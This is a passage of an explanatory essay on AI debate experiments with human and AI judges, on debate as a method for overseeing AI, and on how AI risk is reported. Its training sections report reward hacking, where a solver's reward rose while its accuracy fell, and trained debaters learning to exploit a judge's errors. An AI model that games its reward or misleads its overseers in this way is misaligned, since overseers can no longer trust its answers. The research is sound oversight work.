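Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not. In their study, debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, judges could ask questions, and judges could not look at the story. Later results from Khan and colleagues make the first two reasons less likely, because their debates always lasted three rounds and judges who could ask questions did no better than those who only read the transcript. That leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation, since a few genuine quotations tell a judge much more when the judge cannot skim the text.

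Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence, because without it a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Claims about COVID-19

People come to most public debates with an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate still helps when they do. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 claims that scientific papers had confirmed or refuted, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

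GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not open the sources. Each session had three rounds and took about 11 minutes. Across 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

The reported percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct how the answers changed:

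| Sessions in which the judge was | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 240 | 190 |
| Wrong before, right after | 74 | 79 |
| Right before, wrong after | 43 | 85 |
| Wrong before and after | 91 | 94 |

Judges corrected slightly more mistakes after consultancy than after debate. But they also abandoned 85 right answers after consultancy, about twice as many as after debate, so they were less accurate overall than after debate. Having an opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their answers. This fits the rough estimate from the conspiracy experiments that two opposing cases largely cancel each other out.

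The table also shows how often changes of answer were towards the truth, which a vote at Intelligence Squared cannot show. Turnover in the debate sessions was 26%, and 63% of the changes were towards the truth. From turnover alone, we could not have known whether the debates had helped or confused the judges. Random switching cannot explain the gain in accuracy, since it would have pulled accuracy down towards 50%.

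### Which judges benefited

The advantage of debate over consultancy was statistically significant for judges with mainstream views and not for sceptics:

| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Advantage of debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, however, mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. People who distrust health authorities may also distrust a chatbot, although Rahman and colleagues did not test that explanation. After accounting for each person judging several claims, they could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference between the groups.

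Judges' initial confidence also mattered. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, but only 33% of those held with at least 70% confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of these confident wrong answers, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. In a debate, a second speaker defends the wrong answer, which may give people who are already confident in it a reason to keep it.

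### Accuracy and confidence

Before the sessions, the judges' Brier scores were 0.272 for the debates and 0.266 for the consultancies, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debate, their score improved to 0.231, only a little better than 0.25. After 11 minutes with a consultant, it worsened to 0.335, further from what they would have got by always saying 50%.

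Even 0.231 is disappointing for people who were right 70% of the time, because they would have scored 0.21 by stating 70% confidence in every answer. Overconfidence, particularly in answers they held at more than 80%, worsened their score more than being surer of some answers than others improved it. The scale may have made this worse, because it ran from 0 to 100 even though someone choosing between two answers should never be less than 50% sure of the one they pick.

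The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure of an answer, they were right only 88% of the time. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before the penalty, certainty in the right answer scores 0, 50% scores −1, and confident mistakes score far lower. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, or roughly −0.8 without the penalty. They would have averaged −0.63 without the penalty if they had given their chosen answer 84% every time.

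By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that their judges were underconfident after debates. When these judges were at least 75% sure, which was in about two-thirds of cases, they were right 94% of the time. They had more training than Rahman and colleagues' judges and could rely on verified quotations, either of which might explain the difference. At the Harvard talk, people's confidence rose along with their estimates of existential risk. These experiments suggest that greater confidence after an event is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

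### How fair was the COVID-19 comparison?

The order of the sessions favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited back 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges in the debates were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher than before the consultancies, so they did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

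This problem affects the rise from 63.2% to 70.1% less, because that figure compares the same people before and after a debate. But careful judges might have improved a little just by thinking again for 11 minutes, and the study had no comparison group that did this.

### Unfamiliar technologies

In the next large study, each person took part in only one session, which avoided the ordering problem. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed answers from 507 participants in five experiments on subjects most people know little about, including quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). They first asked a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and aimed for a roughly even mix of people with true and false beliefs. The debate then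 addressed a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

In the main debate experiment, the share of the 92 participants who answered correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people moved to the right answer and four moved away from it. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is effectively no change. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, more than the debate group's rise from 58% to 68%.

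Most of the gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Overall, 53 of the 92 participants were right after the debate. If all 92 had guessed at random, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. The experiment is better evidence that debate moved people in the right direction than that it left them well informed.

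The 16-point gain is also probably too high an estimate. In two of the other experiments, participants read the same kind of debate and answered again before going on to a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, about 320 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. In total, 58 people moved to the right answer and 25 moved away from it, a net gain of about 10 points. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the combined estimate is much more reliable than the 16-point one.

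### Votes, discussion and related questions

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges do better than one. They used the individual answers they had already collected to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and took a majority vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members produced 65.3%, only two more correct groups.

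Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the advantage of voting. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

If each person has a 59% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 63% of the time. If that chance is below one half, voting lowers accuracy, which is partly why the groups did so badly before the debate. Voting can only amplify individuals' existing tendency, so it helps after a debate if the debate has brought most people round to the right answer.

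After reading a debate, some participants joined a text chat of 3 to 10 minutes with other judges, but this did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a change of one person. The gain in accuracy therefore came from reading the debate. A few minutes of typing to strangers is a weak version of the small-group discussion in a deliberative poll, so this result is little evidence of what a whole day of conversation could do.

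In another experiment, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. For example, someone who learned from the supersonic debate that such aircraft had existed might then work out that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight, not a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had heard debated. But the true difference between those two figures could be anywhere from about −15 to +13 points, so the benefit might carry over fully or hardly at all. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a debate on one part of AI risk would improve people's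 judgment about the rest.

### How much the results establish

Putting the main results side by side shows how much the benefit varies:

| | Before, or without help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% before debate, 61% before consultancy | 70% | 60% |
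| Carro and colleagues, main experiment | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy | 58% | 49% |

The judges who did best after a debate were answering questions about a story that the debaters could quote. On real-world claims, where judges couldn't check the evidence, they still chose the wrong one of two answers 30% to 42% of the time. The experiments also differed in their judges, debaters and starting accuracy, so verified quotations may not explain the whole difference. Real-world claims are closer to a debate on AI, and accuracy gains on them were about 7 to 16 points.

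Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case, with a consultant who is wrong half the time and tries to hide it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were 84% accurate when the consultant was right and 37% accurate when the consultant was wrong. A consultant who was right 70% of the time would have left them about as accurate as a debate did, and a more reliable one would have done better. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters, a consultant would have had to be right about 86% of the time to match debate. Where a trustworthy expert exists, asking the expert may be better than arranging a debate.

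The comparison between debate and consultancy, where a judge hears only one adviser, is relevant to AI risk because Soares and an equally able sceptic would give audiences opposite advice. An audience that hears only one of them cannot tell whether that speaker is reliable. If the realistic alternative to a debate is a one-sided talk, debate's advantage over consultancy is roughly the advantage we care about, although real speakers mostly believe what they say.

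A better comparison would let the judge hear both sides without letting the sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes one, with an AI model as the judge. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with two separate consultants arguing for opposing answers, and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions came from hearing a case for each answer. On the harder ones, about two-fifths of it came from the exchange between the debaters. The experiments described here include no published comparison of this kind with human judges. If people respond the same way, reading two good articles on opposite sides might improve accuracy nearly as much as a debate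 on easy questions, but not on hard ones.

Researchers have also seldom given judges the same evidence without any debate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, observe that most of the positive findings come from settings in which the judge cannot see the reference material. In those settings, a debate supplies both facts and arguments, so either could explain a gain in accuracy. Parrish and colleagues separated the two and found that well-chosen passages helped but arguments about them did not. Their judges could also skim the story, so the result might differ for judges who had only the passages. Researchers could easily repeat Khan and colleagues' experiment with a third group of judges who see all the quotations from both debaters but none of their arguments.

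### From the experiment to the public hall

A public debate on AI risk differs from these experiments in many ways, and most of them probably make it harder for the audience to reach the truth:

| In the experiments | In a public hall | Probable effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence that settles the question exists | Some of the evidence does not exist yet | Lower |
| Software verifies quotations in the story experiments | Speakers cite facts that nobody can check on the spot | Lower |
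| One of two answers is correct | A motion may be vague, or both sides partly right | Lower |
| The debater with the wrong answer has to defend something false | Both sides usually believe what they say | Lower |
| The debaters are about equally skilled | One side may be quicker or more charming | Lower |
| Judges read at their own pace | Audiences listen once | Lower |
| Researchers screen out careless judges, and some reward accuracy | Nobody loses anything by voting wrongly | Lower |
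| Judges decide alone | People hear one another laugh and applaud | Lower |
| Judges of stories start with no opinion | Many people arrive with a view | Probably lower |
| A session may last only minutes | The debate lasts 90 minutes or more | Higher |

The speakers' sincerity may be one of the more important differences. Michael and colleagues noticed that their judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although the rules did not tell them to. Catching a lie is useful when one debater has to defend a false answer. But LeCun and Bengio both meant what they said at the Munk Debate, so the audience had to compare two honest readings of incomplete evidence, which is harder than any of the tasks in these experiments.

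Unequal skill between debaters matters because the experimenters worked hard to remove it. Michael and colleagues compare debate with trials in British and American courts, where critics complain that the more skilful or better-funded lawyer has an unfair advantage and that lawyers can hold back evidence to surprise the other side. A debater on stage can also surprise an opponent, by citing an unfamiliar statistic in the closing statement, when nobody has time to answer it. Two human experts might not be equally good at such tactics, as two copies of one model would be.

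Debate can help even judges with strong opinions. Rahman and colleagues found a gain of about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges, and even those who were very confident in a wrong answer changed their minds a third of the time. But these judges were answering narrow questions about masks or antibodies, and could change their answer without giving up their general view of the pandemic. Voting on whether AI poses an existential threat is much closer to voting on one's general view of AI risk.

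The extra time is an advantage. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round or right after switching sides, before the other debater could reply to the point that had persuaded the judge. A theatre audience has to hear the replies. More time may also help the side with the better evidence find it. In 46% of the wrong judgments, the debater with the right answer had overlooked useful evidence in the story.

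More time does not help debaters when the evidence they need does not exist. A public debate about present-day facts, such as what an AI model did in a published test, could resemble the experiments fairly closely if the speakers agreed in advance on which documents to quote. In a debate about the chance of extinction by 2100, speakers could quote facts about the past and present, but they would still disagree about what those facts imply, as the forecasters did after eight weeks.

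## What does this imply for debate as a way to oversee AI?

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, which works only if somebody can tell which answers are good. That becomes difficult when a system produces work its supervisors cannot check, such as a proof thousands of pages long. Debate is one of the methods, known as scalable oversight, by which people or weaker models might supervise systems that know or can do more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so both systems should learn over many debates that honest answers win if, as the researchers hoped, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

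In this proposal, debate is a way to train a system. After training, the system can answer questions without an opponent. Debate therefore succeeds if the system's answers improve, and the judge's beliefs matter only as a means to that. The debaters also choose which answer to defend and may choose the same one, whereas in most of the experiments with human judges, one debater had to defend a false answer.

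### From a large claim to a small one

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a debate can settle a question too big for the judge. Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes are below 100. The right answer is 25, but Alice says 26. The rules require Alice to split the total, so Alice claims 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 upwards. Bob knows the second figure should be 10 and challenges it. Alice splits the 11 into 6 below 75 and 5 from 75 upwards, and Bob challenges the 5. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number. Alice now has to claim, for instance, that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 7 × 13.

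The judge only had to do some addition and test whether one number was prime. For the primes below a million billion, the same method would take about 50 splits. If Alice had given the right total, every split could have been correct too, and Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. A judge who can only check one system's proposed solution is limited to NP, the class of questions whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

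The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good move, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say only experiments can show whether people judge well enough. One of their main worries is that a judge may keep believing a false answer they held before the debate.

Their own experiment used an AI judge, an image classifier. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only six pixels that they chose to reveal. Before revealing any, one debater named the true digit and the other a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, while the classifier could identify only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge had to choose between two digits in the debate and among ten without it. But the liar could use the most convincing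 of nine false digits. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew, at every step, which half of the range contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that real debaters often can't do this. In the debates they ran between people on physics questions, a debater with the wrong answer could often build a long argument with a few bad steps that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

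For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be far too hard to find. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor below a certain point and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without learning something about the factors. He can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

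Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If one of 200 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will find it 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws would overturn it. They think many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments. An expert may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write out a case that a layperson could check line by line.

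The forecasters who argued about AI risk for eight weeks faced a similar difficulty. A sceptic who hasn't found a flaw in a multi-step case for catastrophe can still say it probably has one, whether or not the case is sound.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to solve the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to pick the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice gains by exposing errors in Bob's probabilities and loses by getting their direction wrong.

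Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, Alice has a three-in-four chance of gaining 0.25 and a one-in-four chance of losing 0.75, for an average gain of zero. Alice no longer benefits from a flaw that neither debater can find, because Bob can win without finding it as long as Bob's probabilities are calibrated.

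Honest provers with delicate arguments are at a disadvantage, because Bob can defeat a chain of reasoning by doubting every step a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an argument to be stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For a chain of 300 steps that must all be right, ρ is 300, so a 0.1% chance of error in each step allows up to a 30% chance of error in the conclusion. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of 300 drug trials favour a drug, and 200 of them do. Fifty of those 200 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4, and a 0.1% chance of error in each trial allows at most a 0.4% chance of error in the conclusion.

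If Alice can find only fragile arguments for a true claim, the system rejects it. Rejecting a true claim is usually safer than accepting a false one, but it would prevent an overseer from using some correct answers. The guarantee for honest provers also requires Alice to know the answers to all the subclaims, and the bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

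There is little evidence yet about whether AI systems can learn to debate this way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to do it on questions about long texts. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover often produced subclaims unrelated to the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. The experiment is weak evidence against the method, because the models were small and did poorly on the basic task, and because it did not test obfuscated arguments.

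### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

If developers used debate in training, AI models would probably judge most of the debates, because people are slow and expensive. Early results were modest. In 2024, a study led by Zachary Kenton had weaker models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's gains over consultancy in that study were smaller than in the experiments with hidden stories. Carro and colleagues note that when judges could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

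Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate does help. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than forcing a consultant to defend an assigned answer. The gains are in points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

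| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 |

The two smallest differences could easily be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

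In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges tended to summarise what the critic said and checked solutions much less often than they did without a critic, which suggests that a second opinion can make a weak judge less careful.

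Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This is useful in training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the system for bad reasoning. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the first criticism.

A June 2026 update by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, says that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. The code results in the table fit this, since only the best judge benefited. The puzzle results fit this less clearly, because a judge that could solve only 13% of the puzzles alone benefited as much. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the critic's advantage over it, and Elasky and colleagues say the same about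 their own explanation.

The same debates can also make one model more accurate and another less accurate. Carro and colleagues, whose human judges became more accurate after reading debates, found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. If debate had no effect, changes this large would occur about 4% and 7% of the time, respectively. The team ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges, so a few such results would be unsurprising by chance alone. Both models also started at about 85%, far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

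Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy either. On panels of similar models, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. On more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well debate works as oversight when the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters grows. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. More capable models were better judges on three of four sets of questions, but more capable debaters were not noticeably better at defeating the judge. They estimated from these ratings that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with a gap of 400 points in general ability. Their estimates for three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden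 flaws in code, were between 9% and 14%.

Debate's lead over the other games may be less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. The 51.7% is also an estimate from a fitted model, and the estimates fall further for stronger systems. The study suggests that better judges may help more than weaker debaters, at least for the fairly old models it tested.

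### What happens when debaters train

None of these judges heard debaters that had been trained to persuade them, although such training is the central part of the 2018 proposal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early test of this from 2024, found that training models to win debates about texts raised an AI judge's accuracy by 4 points. Training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

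*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate improves the answers themselves. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, the judge gave eight verdicts on it, and the model's reward was the share of verdicts that the solution was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution and received the rest of the reward. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

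Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the system learns to obtain the reward without doing the task better. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
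| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers, but this improvement was only 2 percentage points. Maintaining accuracy as training continues may be more valuable, because on a task without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The researchers also weakened the judge by not letting it reason before giving a verdict. A rebuttal from the solver helped this weaker judge, though it had made no difference with the ordinary one. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing may therefore not hold for weaker judges or for trained debaters.

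Other results cast some doubt on the idea that truth has an advantage. In one version, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded when solutions were rejected. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The underlying model could learn to recognise correct solutions, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge that they were correct.

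Trained debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors, and Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen unless developers restrict the debaters. They limited the critic to 50 to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. In a concurrent project they discuss, which used easier mathematics problems, the solver became more accurate for a while even as the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Nobody has yet shown that either result carries over to questions without a clear right answer.

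### How an overseer differs from an audience

A developer would adjust an AI debater after each of many thousands of debates to favour whatever the judge rewarded. Human debaters such as Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio aren't trained this way. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers. A speaker who makes a random false claim on stage will get away with it one time in twenty, but an AI trained against the same judge will move towards the kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts. Consistent errors in judgment are therefore much more dangerous when the judge is overseeing an AI than when an audience is voting on a public debate.

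Random mistakes are less dangerous than systematic ones, because they tend to average out over many debates. Human judges who are right only 60% or 70% of the time could still provide a useful training signal if their errors had no pattern. Developers can look for patterns by regularly giving a judge questions with known answers. The Munk Debate's organisers could not do this, because they had only one vote on one motion and no known answer to compare it to.

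An overseer can also often check the last step of an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a dispute about a large change to a program, which narrows to the question of which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. A debate about extinction by 2100 has no last step that a judge can check in this way. Debates about some of the tasks developers most want help with, such as open-ended research or decisions that involve competing values, also lack one, so this advantage may be smallest for those tasks.

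The rules for losing also differ. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if its opponent refutes any one of its claims, however good the others were, whereas an Oxford-style audience can forgive a bad argument if it liked the next one. Irving and colleagues also want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it. Neither an audience member nor an AI judge loses anything by being wrong, but a developer who trains a system with a poor judge ends up with a worse system.

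### Which findings about audiences matter here

Many of the problems with audience votes don't apply to debate as a way to oversee AI. An overseer has no reason to score a debate by subtracting the vote before it from the vote after it, so the popular side's tendency to lose doesn't arise. It also doesn't matter that persuasion fades, because training uses the verdict immediately. Differences in charm matter less when both debaters are copies of one model. Ambiguous motions could still be a problem, but developers can choose clearer questions.

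The experiments on one-sided persuasion are more worrying, because false claims often persuaded people about as well as true ones. Nobody was there to refute the false claims, so the results don't contradict the idea that lies are easy to refute. But they do mean the proposal depends heavily on the opponent, because the judge has little other protection if the opponent is weak or stops trying.

People's resistance to correction counts more directly against using debate to oversee AI. Debate did not correct most of the judges' confident errors about COVID-19. Judges who share a belief are likely to make the same errors, and training would push debaters towards whatever those judges already thought. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them or taking a majority vote, but a vote helps only if most of the judges don't share the error.

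The forecasters' failure to converge raises the same problem for questions about AI. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't working if, at the end, each new statement still swings the judge's opinion. The sceptics and the concerned group would have passed that test and still ended far apart. If members of both groups judged the same debate about whether a new AI system is safe, they could reward opposite answers. A system trained on those judgments would then learn to give the answers preferred by whichever group the developer had hired as judges.

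## How should AI risk be debated and reported if the aim is accuracy?

Unlike a developer who trains AI through debate, someone who organises a public debate or writes a news story about AI risk usually gets one attempt and has no known correct answer to check the result against. But they decide who speaks, what the audience hears about expert opinion, how to word the risk and what to measure.

### Equal time

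An Oxford-style debate gives both sides the same number of speakers and minutes, and journalists often quote one expert on each side. Critics call this false balance when nearly all experts agree, because the audience may conclude that experts are evenly divided.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether presenting one expert from each side distorts people's view of expert agreement even when they can see the true split. About 400 Americans each saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with a statement, and about half also read a short comment from one economist on each side. On a carbon tax, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed. On the minimum wage, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. Where the economists mostly agreed, the comments made people think there was less agreement, and less basis for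 government policy, even though the percentages were on the same screen. The comments made little difference where the economists were already divided.

Koehler measured what people thought experts believed, and people's own beliefs may change less. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked 714 Americans what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97%. People who read nothing first said 69% on average, and people who read a news article that balanced mainstream scientists against contrarians said 64%. The article had no statistically clear effect on their own acceptance of climate change. People who read about the 97% figure before the article said 86%, so the figure raised estimates much more than the article lowered them. Northwestern University (2022) describes a similar study,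 in which a statement of the consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers.

Inviting speakers in proportion to expert opinion seems to work less well than warning the audience about false balance. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020), 887 people watched mock television discussions about a vaccine for a made-up disease. Five advocates and one opponent protected viewers' attitudes towards the vaccine no better than three on each side, but a short warning about false balance before the programme did help.

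An organiser can't just copy that warning for a debate on AI. It works by telling viewers to give one side less weight, which is fair only if we know which side has the evidence. A neutral statement of how expert opinion divides would be easier to defend. Koehler's results also suggest that equal time does less damage on a subject like the minimum wage than on one like the carbon tax, so the damage it does in a debate on AI may depend on how divided AI researchers are.

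### How divided AI researchers are

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked them to assume that AI will one day outperform people at every task, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result is extremely bad, for example human extinction. The last column converts their answers into a panel of four speakers:

| Estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share of researchers | Speakers out of four |
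|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 58% | 2.3 |
| At least 10% | 38% | 1.5 |
| At least 25% | about 10% | 0.4 |

Having two debaters on each side is therefore close to fair if the dispute is whether the risk is above 5% or 10%, but quite misleading if the dispute is whether it is above 25%. The audience can't tell which of these disputes it is watching from a motion that AI "poses an existential threat".

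The choice of speakers can mislead even when each side has a fair number of them. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Neither man would represent the roughly half of researchers in the 2023 survey who gave an answer between 5% and 25%. Koehler suggests, as one possible explanation for false balance, that people who see two opposing experts sort all opinion into two camps and then drift towards the midpoint. Here the midpoint would be about 50%, ten times the researchers' median of 5%.

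A newer survey seems to point the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in summer 2024. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control problems, and 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives.

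The two surveys are compatible. Someone who puts extinction at 5% may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. A journalist would be wrong to write that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction, but reporting only that most put the risk at 5% or more would leave out how few consider it their main concern. The results of both surveys also depend on who chose to answer. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from about 4% of the people they emailed.

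Definitions can make an even larger difference. In the University of Queensland's survey *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of that by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progress is rapid. Headlines giving experts' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe as "over 10%" and as "1%" could both be accurate, but readers would not know that the two groups had answered different questions.

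### Raising an objection and answering it

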